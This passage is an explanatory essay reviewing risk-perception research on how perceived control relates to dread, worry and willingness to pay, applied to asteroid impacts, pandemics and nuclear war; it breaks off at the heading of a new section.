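# Perceived control and public concern about unlikely catastrophes: pandemics, asteroid impact and nuclear war

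## What perceived control means and why the evidence seems to conflict

Since the 1970s, psychologists who study risk perception, or how people judge dangers, have asked people to rate hazards such as handguns and nuclear power. People rate each hazard for how risky it is, how many people it might kill, how well scientists understand it and how much anyone can control it. The control ratings are a rough measure of perceived control, which is a person's belief that someone can influence a danger or its effect on them.

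The best-known finding in this work is that the hazards people rate as uncontrollable also tend to be the ones they dread, in a cluster of ratings that researchers call dread risk. This suggests that people who feel powerless over a pandemic or a nuclear war should be more frightened than people who do not, but in some surveys the people who think something can be done worry more. In *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing* (2024), worry rose very slightly with the belief that individuals could control the disease (a regression coefficient of 0.05, against 0.47 for the perceived impact on individuals) and did not vary with the belief that society could control it. The evidence seems to conflict partly because researchers use "control" and "concern" for several different things, and partly because they make two different kinds of comparison.

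Low-probability catastrophic risks are unlikely to strike in any given year but would kill enormous numbers of people. How unlikely they are varies widely. Asteroids more than 140 meters across, big enough to damage a whole region, hit Earth about once in 25,000 years on average. In Popular Science's *How often do asteroids come near Earth?*, the asteroid researcher Richard Binzel converted that to a chance of less than one percent per century. An asteroid of a kilometer or more would probably cool the planet if it hit. Published estimates of the average interval between such impacts range from 500,000 years, in Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats*, to 700,000 years, given by NASA researchers in *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)*.

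A severe pandemic is much more likely than a large asteroid impact. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) simulated outbreaks by computer and put the chance of one as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent a year. That compounds to roughly even odds over 25 years, which is the figure the paper's publisher, the Center for Global Development, gives to general readers. On these numbers, a twenty-year-old with sixty years to live will probably see another pandemic of that size, and has about one chance in four hundred of seeing a 140-meter asteroid hit. COVID-19 killed well under one percent of humanity, though, so it falls short of a global catastrophic risk, the usual name for a danger that could kill a large share of the human population. There is no long record of nuclear wars from which to calculate a probability,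 so any estimate rests on judgment.

### Control over what, and by whom

*A guide to constructs of control* (Skinner, 1996) analyzes more than 100 of psychologists' terms for control by separating the agents of control from its means and its ends. For catastrophes, the ends worth separating are exposure (whether the danger reaches a person), prevention (whether the event happens) and survival (whether a person exposed to the danger survives).

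*Social cognitive theory* (Bandura, 1999) distinguishes people who act for themselves, people who rely on intermediaries, and people who act together. Proxy control is control that someone else, such as a government or a space agency, exercises on people's behalf. Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can reduce a danger. Bandura does not include God, but research on threats to human survival should, because a person who trusts God to keep humanity alive believes that the danger is under control and may see no reason for people to act. This belief differs from fatalism, the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does.

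Two further beliefs concern the protective action itself. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the action, and response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the danger. A person can hold either belief without the other.

A seat belt gives its wearer some control over surviving a crash but does nothing to prevent one. Once a carmaker has fitted the belt, the wearer doesn't depend on anyone else to use it. Almost anyone can buckle up, so low self-efficacy is rarely the problem. A driver who leaves the belt off because he thinks it is useless lacks response efficacy.

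A vaccine is more complicated. Each person decides whether to take it, but only after companies and governments have made it available. It lowers that person's own chance of falling ill or dying, but it can stop an epidemic only if enough other people take it too. A man may be sure he can get to the clinic but doubt that the injection works, in which case he has self-efficacy without response efficacy. His neighbor may trust the injection completely but lack collective efficacy because she doubts that enough people will turn up. A survey item on whether "the disease can be controlled" would not tell them apart.

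Individuals can do almost nothing themselves to stop an asteroid. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moonlet of a larger asteroid, and changed its path. According to *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), a similar mission could plausibly turn away an object roughly the size of Dimorphos, given years to decades of notice. This control over prevention is entirely proxy control, and it is partly hypothetical. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that NASA's planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, told a scientific meeting that the agency had located only about 40 percent of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids above 140 meters, and that space officials acknowledged that no means of deflecting one currently exists. A citizen who feels safe from asteroids is therefore trusting an agency, perhaps more than its own claims would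 justify. If a warning came too late for deflection, that citizen could still leave the impact area, which would be personal control over exposure.

An arms treaty is also a means of prevention, but the governments that sign it depend on each other, so a citizen who trusts her own leaders may still doubt the other side's. She can press for a treaty by voting or demonstrating. If she finds it easy to sign a petition but thinks her signature is useless, she has high self-efficacy and low response efficacy. She may also build a shelter, which affects her chance of surviving a war but not the chance that one happens.

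Researchers seldom measure all of this. In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) measured two of these beliefs separately. They had 125 people in and around Pittsburgh rate 83 environmental hazards, using one scale for how far governments could reduce each hazard and another for how far the respondent could as an individual. Across hazards, ratings of government control rose and fell with ratings of ease of regulation, but ratings of individual control did not clearly belong to any group of related ratings. The hazards that people thought a government could manage were therefore not reliably the ones they thought they could manage themselves. Only about twenty people filled in most of the scales, so the pattern is suggestive.

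In the same data, hazards that scored higher on the government-control factor were judged slightly *more* risky overall, the opposite of what would be expected if control reassures people. The coefficient was small (0.06, against 0.57 for harm to humans), and Willis and colleagues called its sign counterintuitive. But they also noted that earlier studies had found relationships in both directions, and that several had found no significant relationship. The link between control and judged riskiness is much less settled than the fame of dread risk would suggest.

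### What researchers count as concern

Researchers measure concern in at least four ways. Some measure perceived risk, which is a person's judgment of how likely and how harmful a danger is. Others measure worry, which is repeated uneasy thought about a possible future harm. Some ask how much people want the government to do, and others record what people do themselves.

These measures need not move together. *Worry and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) found only a weak correlation between ratings of risk and ratings of worry, even for the same hazard. Sjöberg's explanation was that judging a risk is mostly an intellectual matter and worrying an emotional one. In health research the correlation is typically around 0.3, so differences in one account for about nine percent of the differences in the other. A person can, without contradiction, rate an asteroid impact as a terrible risk and never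 worry about it. In *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing*, people who thought infection more probable even worried very slightly less, perhaps because they had grown used to the virus.

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about what drives people's wish for government action. Sjöberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, reported that people's risk ratings mostly followed the probability of harm, while their demand for risk reduction mostly followed its severity. His respondents rated the risk of catching a cold as high as or higher than that of getting AIDS, though hardly anyone would want public money divided that way. Slovic (1999), in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?*, replied that the study design produced this result. He argued that asking about the "risk of catching a cold" encourages people to read "risk" as probability alone, and that a second study, of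 home insurance customers, covered only fairly probable losses.

Slovic's objection is strongest for rare catastrophes, since we can infer little from fairly probable losses about how people treat very improbable ones. If Sjöberg is right, people might call an asteroid impact a small risk and still want money spent on preventing it. *Determinants of priority for risk reduction* (2000), which gave questionnaires to 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 nonexperts, provides less reason to expect that. Worry largely explained who wanted more action, and it depended heavily on judged probability. But people who worry more do not always demand more action. Lund, Nordfjærn and Rundmo (2012) found that younger people worried more about injuries and thought accidents more probable than older people did, but asked for less to be done.

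It also matters whose risk a question is about. In *The Perceived Risk of Terrorism* (Sjöberg, 2002), Swedish respondents rated the risk to others above the risk to themselves, which Sjöberg took as a sign that they felt able to protect themselves. Answers about the risk to "you" may therefore reflect a sense of personal control that answers about the risk to "people in Sweden" would not.

Behavior is the hardest measure of concern to use across catastrophes, because it depends on whether people can do anything. People could wash their hands against COVID-19, and *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* (2020) reports that worry, risk perception and controllability each helped predict whether people intended to take precautions. Nobody has a comparable daily precaution against asteroids. A researcher who measured concern by counting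 precautions would find almost no concern about asteroids, however worried people were, and might conclude that a lack of control makes people indifferent when it had only left them without a way to act.

### Comparing hazards and comparing people

In this invented example, three people rate three dangers from 1 to 7, first for how much they think someone can control each danger and then for how much they worry about it.

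| | Car crash | Pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | control 5, worry 1 | control 3, worry 3 | control 1, worry 5 |
| Ben | control 6, worry 2 | control 4, worry 4 | control 2, worry 6 |
| Carla | control 7, worry 3 | control 5, worry 5 | control 3, worry 7 |
| Average | control 6, worry 2 | control 4, worry 4 | control 2, worry 6 |

A researcher who compares hazards looks at the averages in the bottom row. Control falls from 6 to 4 to 2 while worry rises from 2 to 4 to 6, so the researcher concludes that people worry more about what they cannot control. A researcher who compares people reads down one column. In every column, Carla sees the most control and worries the most, Ana sees the least and worries the least, and Ben is in between on both. The same nine pairs of ratings therefore give a perfect negative correlation across the averages and a perfect positive correlation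 within each column. Pooling all nine pairs gives a correlation of −0.6, which hides the positive relationship among people rating the same hazard.

The arithmetic is straightforward. Nuclear war differs from a car crash in much more than controllability, above all in how many people it would kill, and any of those differences could produce the worry in the bottom row. Reading down a column holds the danger fixed, but the people differ. Carla may follow the news more closely than Ana, and so both know more about what can be done and worry more.

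Real ratings are less neat, but the correlations between them still depend heavily on what is compared. Willis and colleagues report that when Paul Slovic's group reanalyzed its own ratings of 30 hazards, dread and judged riskiness correlated at 0.68 across hazards, with ratings averaged over people. Across people, one hazard at a time, the average correlation was much weaker, at 0.19, but still positive. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997) surveyed 131 residents of Norwich for *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"* and also found that some strong correlations between averaged ratings disappeared at the level of individuals. Most of the links between a hazard's characteristics and its perceived risk survived, however, so it would be wrong to dismiss comparisons of hazards as a product of averaging.

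Most critics of the older studies had made two changes at once. They stopped averaging ratings across people, and they compared people instead of hazards. To separate the effects of these changes, Willis and colleagues had 30 people rate 34 hazards and analyzed the same ratings in three ways. The hazards' characteristics accounted for 81 percent of the variation in overall risk when hazards were compared on averaged ratings, 62 percent when hazards were compared within each person's ratings, and 48 percent when people were compared hazard by hazard. In *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) repeated the exercise in Santiago, Chile, with more conventional hazards, and found that averaging and the choice of comparison mattered about equally. Willis and colleagues had dropped the control scales from that round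 of ratings, so their percentages do not show how control relates to overall risk.

Neither comparison shows how a person's worry would change if their beliefs about control changed. Carla may worry about nuclear war because she thinks treaties work and so the subject deserves her attention, or she may have started worrying first and learned about treaties by reading up on the subject. To tell which, a researcher would have to change what people believe about control and then measure their worry, or at least follow the same people over time.

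## Why hazards beyond people's control are dreaded more

Research on control and dread grew out of a claim about voluntary risk. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much danger the public would accept from a technology in return for its benefits. He inferred the answer from figures on deaths and benefits instead of a survey, assuming that society had already found a roughly optimal balance by trial and error. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report his two main conclusions in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The first is that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit can be eight times as dangerous. The second is that the public will tolerate risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food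 preservatives, that bring the same benefit.

A skier chooses to ski and also steers her own way down, so Starr's figures could not separate the effect of choosing a risk from the effect of controlling it. The figures also recorded the risks people put up with, which may differ from the risks they would accept if asked. When psychologists did ask, most respondents thought the current risks of most activities were too high. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, reported that respondents did not share Starr's belief that society had already struck the right balance.

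### How the psychometric method works

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, put Starr's question to 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. The members of this civic organization were more liberal and more interested in the environment than most Americans. The participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from handguns and nuclear power to swimming and food coloring. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 American adults recruited online, keeping the questions as close to the originals as they could.

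Some respondents first judged how risky each item was for society. They gave the item with the least risk of death a 10 and rated the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky. The other respondents judged benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. One scale was for controllability, and the others covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

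The wording of two of these scales affects how the results can be interpreted. For control, respondents rated how far they could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence" while engaging in the activity. A respondent who trusts regulators to keep nuclear plants safe should still give nuclear power a low score, because her own skill does not affect the plants' safety. For dread, respondents rated whether people in general have learned to live with the risk and can think about it calmly, or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction". A respondent could therefore report a dread that he did not feel himself.

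The researchers then averaged each hazard's ratings on each scale across people. In 2013 nuclear power had the lowest average for control, 2.19, and the highest for dread, 5.28. Swimming averaged 5.56 for control and 1.88 for dread. Across the 30 hazards, the correlation between average control and average dread was −0.70.

Nine scales produce 36 such correlations, too many to interpret one at a time. Factor analysis replaces the scales with a few weighted combinations of them, called factors, chosen to keep as much of the variation between hazards as possible. The correlation between a scale and a factor is the scale's loading. In 2013 controllability had a loading of −0.88 on one factor, so that factor accounted for 77 percent (0.88 squared) of the variation in average control ratings. Two factors together accounted for 84 percent of the variation in all nine scales.

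The researchers name the factors themselves, based on which scales load heavily on each. One factor became known as dread risk and the other as unknown risk, because the latter groups hazards that seem new, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. The table gives the loadings of seven scales in both studies, with some signs reversed so that a higher number always means more of the quality in the left-hand column.

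| Quality of the hazard | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not understood by those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
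| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In the original study, lack of control loaded mainly on unknown risk. It loaded heavily on dread risk only in later work, including the 2013 replication, and Fox-Glassman and Weber concluded that dread risk now reflects controllability more strongly than it used to. Some of this change is an artifact of the method, because loadings depend on where the analysis places its two axes. The correlation between two scales does not depend on the axes, and it can be approximated from the table by multiplying the two scales' loadings on each factor and adding the products. For uncontrollable and dreaded hazards, this gives (0.83 × 0.67) + (0.24 × 0.60), or 0.70, in 1978 and (0.34 × −0.20) + (0.88 × 0.90), or 0.72, in 2013. The link between lack of control and dread was therefore about as strong in the 1970s as it was 35 years later, although it appeared mainly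 in a different factor.

The link between low perceived control and dread is one of the most lasting findings in this field. Respondents rated the average hazard as more controllable in 2013 than in 1978 (4.32 against 3.73), but average dread barely changed (2.84 against 2.85). This hints that a general gain in perceived control does not reduce dread. The evidence is weak, though, because the two groups of respondents were very different, and people may use a seven-point scale to rank hazards against each other rather than to rate them in absolute terms.

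None of the 30 items was a weapon of mass destruction. Slovic's group later applied the method to longer lists, and his *Perception of Risk* (1987) mapped 81 hazards on the two factors. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread risk. Nuclear war was at the far end of the dread axis but on the better-known side of the other axis, because people believed they understood fairly well what such a war would do. The 81 hazards were technologies, products and activities, and did not include epidemics or asteroids.

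The longer lists also came with a different control question. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993), which reanalyzed 175 people's ratings of 90 hazards, reports that this version asked how far proper action could reduce the likelihood or number of deaths. The question didn't specify who would act, so a respondent could rate nuclear war controllable because governments could sign treaties, or uncontrollable because he could do nothing himself, and both answers would go into the same average. Studies that report "uncontrollable" as part of dread risk have thus combined personal control over survival with anyone's control over the likelihood or number of deaths.

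### Dread and judged riskiness

Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard scored on the dread factor as a whole, the riskier laypeople judged it, the more they wanted its risks reduced, and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. But the ratings of control provide little evidence that each characteristic in that factor, including control, has the same effect.

In 1978 the correlation between controllability and perceived risk across the 30 hazards was −0.04, which is close to zero. The averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published for 2013 yield a correlation of about −0.16, but it falls to about zero when nuclear power is excluded. People rated handguns and smoking as fairly controllable but very risky, and X-rays and vaccinations as less controllable than average but not very risky. *Rating the Risks*, an early paper from Slovic's group, reports that the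 risk judgments of students and League members could be predicted almost perfectly from their ratings of dread, their ratings of how deadly a mishap would be, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, with perceived control adding nothing further.

Fox-Glassman and Weber also fitted a regression with all nine scales, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. In this model the sign of control reversed, and each additional point of controllability went with 14.7 more points of perceived risk, on a measure where the averages for the 30 hazards ranged from 17 to 77. This number is weak evidence, because the model estimates nine closely related effects from only 30 hazards, and small changes in the list could change it a lot. But its direction matches the slightly positive coefficient for government control that Willis and colleagues found among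 environmental hazards.

Gregory and Mendelsohn had already argued that dread and perceived risk are different things. In their regressions on 84 of the 90 hazards, the number of deaths that people expected in an average year strongly affected perceived risk (a standardized coefficient of 0.37) but barely affected dread (0.05). Catastrophic potential raised dread but not perceived risk. A person may thus regard smoking as riskier than nuclear power, because it kills far more people, yet dread only nuclear power. They left out the control scale because they reasoned that risk managers can't change whether a hazard is controllable, so they did not test which of the two ratings control would have predicted. They also dropped warfare and terrorism from the list.

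Taken together, these studies show a solid link between lack of control and dread, and hardly any between lack of control and judged riskiness.

Some of the link with dread is probably due to other qualities of the hazards. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. People who imagine disasters on that scale have reason to dread nuclear power whether or not they feel any control over it. In a rough calculation from the correlations that Fox-Glassman and Weber published, the correlation between control and dread falls from −0.70 to about −0.48 when we compare only hazards with the same rating for catastrophic potential. About half of the variation that control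 and dread share therefore remains, though the hazards may also differ in ways that no one asked about.

### Do the averages describe anyone?

The oldest objection to the method is that averages hide differences between people, and it applies to control more than to anything else on the questionnaire. Fox-Glassman and Weber measured how far respondents agreed in their ranking of the hazards, using a coefficient from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The coefficient was 0.24 for controllability, the lowest of the nine scales, compared with 0.76 for how well science understands each risk. Handguns averaged 4.92 out of 7 for controllability, but that average could combine gun owners who trust their own care with people who were thinking about being shot.

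Early research already suggested that people do not all organize hazards in the same way. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* describes work by Tiemann and Tiemann, who sorted respondents into four types: those who attended mainly to benefits, those who attended mainly to risks, those who saw many activities as both dangerous and useful, and a polarized group who thought that whatever was useful was also safe. Johnson and Tversky found that when people compared hazards directly, without the researchers' scales, they put homicide close to war and terrorism, although its profile on the scales was very different. Slovic and colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

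In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg argued that the scales explain most of the variation in perceived risk only because averaging the ratings removes the differences between people, and that they explain only about a fifth of the variation in the raw ratings. He also doubted that dread causes perceived risk. People who have decided that something is very dangerous will naturally say they dread it, so the strong correlation between the two may not explain why they see it as dangerous.

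Defenders of the method have a reasonable answer to the first of these criticisms but a weaker one to the second. Whether averaging is a mistake depends on the question. A government that wants to know which of 30 technologies will frighten the public needs to compare hazards, and for that purpose disagreement between respondents is noise. Willis and colleagues also found that the pattern weakens but does not vanish when researchers stop averaging. Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005), in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, used a form of factor analysis that keeps respondents, hazards and scales separate. They again found dread risk and unknown risk, and that people differ in how much each matters to them.

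Comparisons of different hazards do not show that a person who feels more control over a particular danger will fear it less. Kwon, Yoo and Song (2020) tested this in *Korean Consumers' Recognition of Risks Depending on the Provision of Safety Information*, an online survey of 600 adults about household chemicals. These were a sensitive subject in South Korea, where toxic humidifier disinfectants had killed many people. The researchers expected consumers who thought the risks more controllable to think them smaller, but controllability had no effect on perceived risk, whereas fear and catastrophic potential did.

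In the same survey, respondents read an assessment of the hazards and answered the questions, then read how to use the products safely and answered again. After they read the safety instructions, their ratings of controllability rose, but so did their fear and perceived risk. The safety advice itself may not have caused the added fear, because there was no comparison group and the second round may have alarmed people simply by making them think about poisonous chemicals for longer.

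### How control reassures a person

There is good evidence that feeling in control makes people think they personally are less likely to be harmed. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 American college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. Some events were good, such as owning a home, and others were bad, such as having a heart attack before the age of 40. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Since a whole group can't be below its own average, at least some of them were wrong. This tendency to think oneself less at risk than comparable people, called the optimistic bias, was strongest for the bad events that students considered controllable.

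Weinstein's explanation was that people know their own precautions and forget that others take precautions too. A student who is asked about alcoholism, for example, recalls that he drinks little but does not consider that most of his classmates could say the same. In a second study, Weinstein had students list whatever made their own chances better or worse, then showed some of them other students' lists. This reduced their bias but did not eliminate it. When a danger is uncontrollable, people have no precautions to remember, so they have no basis for this comparison.

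Experience can strengthen the illusion. Slovic and colleagues point out that bad drivers, who go too fast and follow too closely, still make trip after trip without an accident, and each safe trip seems to confirm their skill. The crashes they hear about on the news happen to other people. Most people think they are better drivers than average, and most also think the products they use are less likely to hurt them than to hurt others.

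In *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002) combined the results of studies that had measured both, and found that greater perceived control went with moderately greater optimistic bias. The relationship is consistent enough to trust, but it leaves most of the variation in optimism unexplained. Optimistic bias also concerns how people compare their own risk with that of others, so someone who believes their neighbors are in terrible danger can show the bias without being calm.

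Control may reassure people even when it does not change the odds. Miller (1979), in *Controllability and Human Stress*, proposed that a person who controls an unpleasant event can be sure it will not go beyond what she can bear, because she can stop it, while someone without control cannot be sure of this. On this account, control matters because it limits the worst outcome a person has to consider. That would help explain why lack of control is associated with dread in the psychometric studies but has so little to do with judged riskiness, which depends heavily on how many deaths people expect. The psychometric data do not test this explanation.

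Starr's statistics did not separate control from choice, but the two have opposite effects on perceived risk. In *Unpacking Perceived Control in Risk Perception*, Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007) argued that "perceived control" had combined two beliefs: that a person can influence the outcome once exposed to a danger, and that the person chose to be exposed, which they called volition. An airline passenger, for example, has chosen to fly but cannot influence the landing. In their experiments, control over the outcome lowered perceived risk, but volition raised it. People who imagined having chosen the risk expected to regret the choice if it went wrong, and this anticipated regret made the risk seem larger.

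In the 2013 survey ratings, involuntary hazards were generally dreaded more, with a correlation of 0.39, but they were also rated much less controllable. The published correlations imply that among hazards rated equally controllable, the correlation reverses to about −0.40, meaning that people dreaded voluntary hazards more. Gregory and Mendelsohn found a milder effect in the older and larger set of ratings. Involuntary hazards evoked more dread when voluntariness was the only predictor, but the difference nearly disappeared once they accounted for other characteristics.

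This finding weakens the common argument that people dread nuclear war because no one asked for their consent. If Nordgren and colleagues are right, the lack of choice should make such a war slightly less frightening, and the dread has to come from the lack of control. Starr could still be right about what the public tolerates, since a person may feel that skiing is riskier because he chose it and still think nobody else should stop him.

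### Fear and anger

The appraisal theory of emotion also links fear to a lack of control. It holds that what people feel depends on how they interpret their situation. Fear goes with seeing the outcome as uncertain and controlled by circumstances or other people. Anger goes with feeling certain about what happened, blaming someone for it, and feeling able to respond. Both emotions are unpleasant, but they should have opposite effects on how dangerous the world seems.

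Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, Anger, and Risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more chances. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. When the researchers induced fear or anger, the difference in people's sense of control statistically accounted for the difference in their risk estimates.

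About two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) ran an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. They randomly assigned some participants to write about what made them most afraid about the attacks and others to write about what made them most angry. Each group also saw and heard news material chosen to strengthen that emotion. All participants then estimated the chances of various events over the next year, for themselves and for the average American.

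Participants in the fear condition estimated risks as higher and planned more precautions than those in the anger condition. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 percent of that gap, since women reported more fear and men more anger. Anger also increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear increased support for building better relations with Muslim countries.

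Because this study made randomly chosen participants more afraid, it can show that fear raised their risk estimates, a causal claim the psychometric surveys cannot support. But the experimenters changed participants' emotions without telling them that terrorism had become easier or harder to prevent, so the study only indirectly supports the link from control to fear. That link rests on appraisal theory and the earlier laboratory work. Most participants were also far from any attack, and their estimates were implausibly high. On average, they put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within the year at about one in five, and the average American's at nearly one in two.

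Those last figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that optimistic bias needs control. Private citizens have almost no control over terrorism, yet people thought they were less than half as exposed to it as everybody else. Perhaps they felt some control over whether to fly or visit Manhattan, or perhaps they were thinking of where they lived. People in a small town in Nebraska could be right that they were safer than the average American. The survey question does not distinguish between these explanations.

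### From everyday hazards to catastrophes

Of this evidence, the findings on personal reassurance apply least to asteroid impacts, severe pandemics and nuclear war. Weinstein's students could feel safer than their classmates because an illness or a divorce happens to some people and not others, but an asteroid big enough to cool the planet would endanger all of them. Someone who believes that an event would kill nearly everyone cannot imagine a comparable group faring worse, or expect good habits to protect her. A pandemic infects only some people, so people can believe that their own caution will protect them. Nuclear war leaves less room for that belief, which depends on whether people think that shelter or distance from a target would save them.

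Drivers become overconfident after making many trips safely, but no one can gain similar experience with nuclear war. People may find it reassuring to have lived through many years without one, but that isn't because of any skill of theirs.

Some catastrophes may also provoke less anger than others, because anger requires someone to blame. People can be angry with a foreign leader who threatens war or a government that mishandled an epidemic, and by Lerner's results that anger should make the danger look smaller to them. Nobody is to blame for an asteroid on a natural orbit. People might be angry with a space agency that failed to find it in time, but only once they knew it was coming.

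Another problem is what the studies measured. Weinstein's participants judged how likely something was to happen, as did participants in most of the studies that Klein and Helweg-Larsen combined. Most of the questions about terrorism were also about likelihood. Worry and judged likelihood are only weakly related, so a belief that lowers the estimate may not reduce worry, and a person who feels able to act may even worry more. The dread ratings in the psychometric studies are closer to a measure of emotion, but respondents were describing what people in general feel when they think about a hazard, not how often they thought about it themselves. Someone who gives nuclear war the top rating for dread may not have thought about it for months, and believing that it is terrible and that he can't prevent it gives him no reason to think about it tomorrow. The dread ratings also leave out the odds,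 which people may disregard anyway when an outcome is horrible enough, a tendency that Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect.

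## How people respond to very small chances of disaster

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that when a possible outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on it and pay too little attention to its likelihood. He claimed that large differences in the odds change people's behavior much less than economic theory predicts, not that people ignore the odds altogether. People can err in either direction. Someone who vividly imagines a plane crash may refuse to fly, while someone who has never pictured a flood may ignore a considerable lifetime risk of one.

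In economic theory, the amount a person would pay to remove a small risk should be nearly proportional to the risk. Someone who would pay $20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying should pay close to $200 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance. Experiments on probability neglect test whether the amounts people say they would pay rise this way, and whether frightening people makes the amounts rise less.

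### How fear changes what people will pay

In an experiment that Sunstein considers the clearest evidence, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to get out of an imaginary study. Some were told that the study carried a chance of losing $20, and others that it carried a chance of a brief, painful but harmless electric shock. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, the median payments were $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent.

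Sunstein then asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student received one of four versions at random. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the question either gave no details of the cancer or described it as gruesome, intensely painful and eating away at the internal organs. Students ticked one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more". *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports the same experiment with 67 students at Harvard Law School. The table gives mean payments, with medians in parentheses.

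| Students and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) | 2.7 |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) | 4.1 |
| Harvard, gruesome | $212 ($200) | $250 ($100) | 1.2 |

If payments were proportional to risk, every ratio in the last column would be 10. At Harvard, the gruesome description more than tripled what students would pay to remove the smaller risk but hardly changed what they would pay to remove the larger one. The description's effect on these ratios was statistically significant at Harvard but not at Chicago.

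The answer form may have produced some of this pattern. A student who would pay $25 to remove the smaller risk could show a roughly tenfold increase by ticking $200 or $400, but a student who would pay $200 had no box for $2,000. The gruesome description raised the starting amount, which left less room for an increase. The two Harvard groups that read this description had only 13 and 15 students.

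Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran another Harvard experiment, without such a ceiling. They asked students how much someone would have to pay them to accept an electric shock, under rules that committed students to going through with it if their price was low enough. When the shock would follow that day's class, the median student wanted $50, whether the shock was certain or 1 percent likely. When it was a year away, the medians were $100 for a certain shock and $50 for a 1 percent chance. The difference between the certain and 1 percent groups was not statistically significant in either case. Each group had 12 to 23 students, and a few students demanded enormous sums, so the experiment could easily have missed a twofold difference, though it is much less likely to have missed a hundredfold one.

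People can also be insensitive to small probabilities without being afraid. Sunstein reports that Howard Kunreuther, who studies disaster insurance, and his colleagues found that people would pay about the same average premium to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these numbers, and one in a million is hard to judge on its own. But comparison does not solve the problem. In a study of serious injuries, people would pay only 20 percent more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut was three times as big. Unfamiliarity with small numbers can explain why payments barely vary with the risk, and fear helps explain why they are sometimes so high.

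On this evidence, most people would see little difference between asteroid impacts that happen every 25,000 years and those that happen every 500,000 years. Zeckhauser and Sunstein used a major asteroid impact in the next year as an example of a danger so unlikely that governments should not plan around the worst case.

Worry may respond to the odds even less than spending does. Sunstein describes a study in which people named the most they would pay for risky investments. Their prices changed with the probability of a loss, but their reported worry changed little. Someone could make sensible decisions about a remote danger and still worry about it as if it were likely.

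### Paying nothing or paying a great deal

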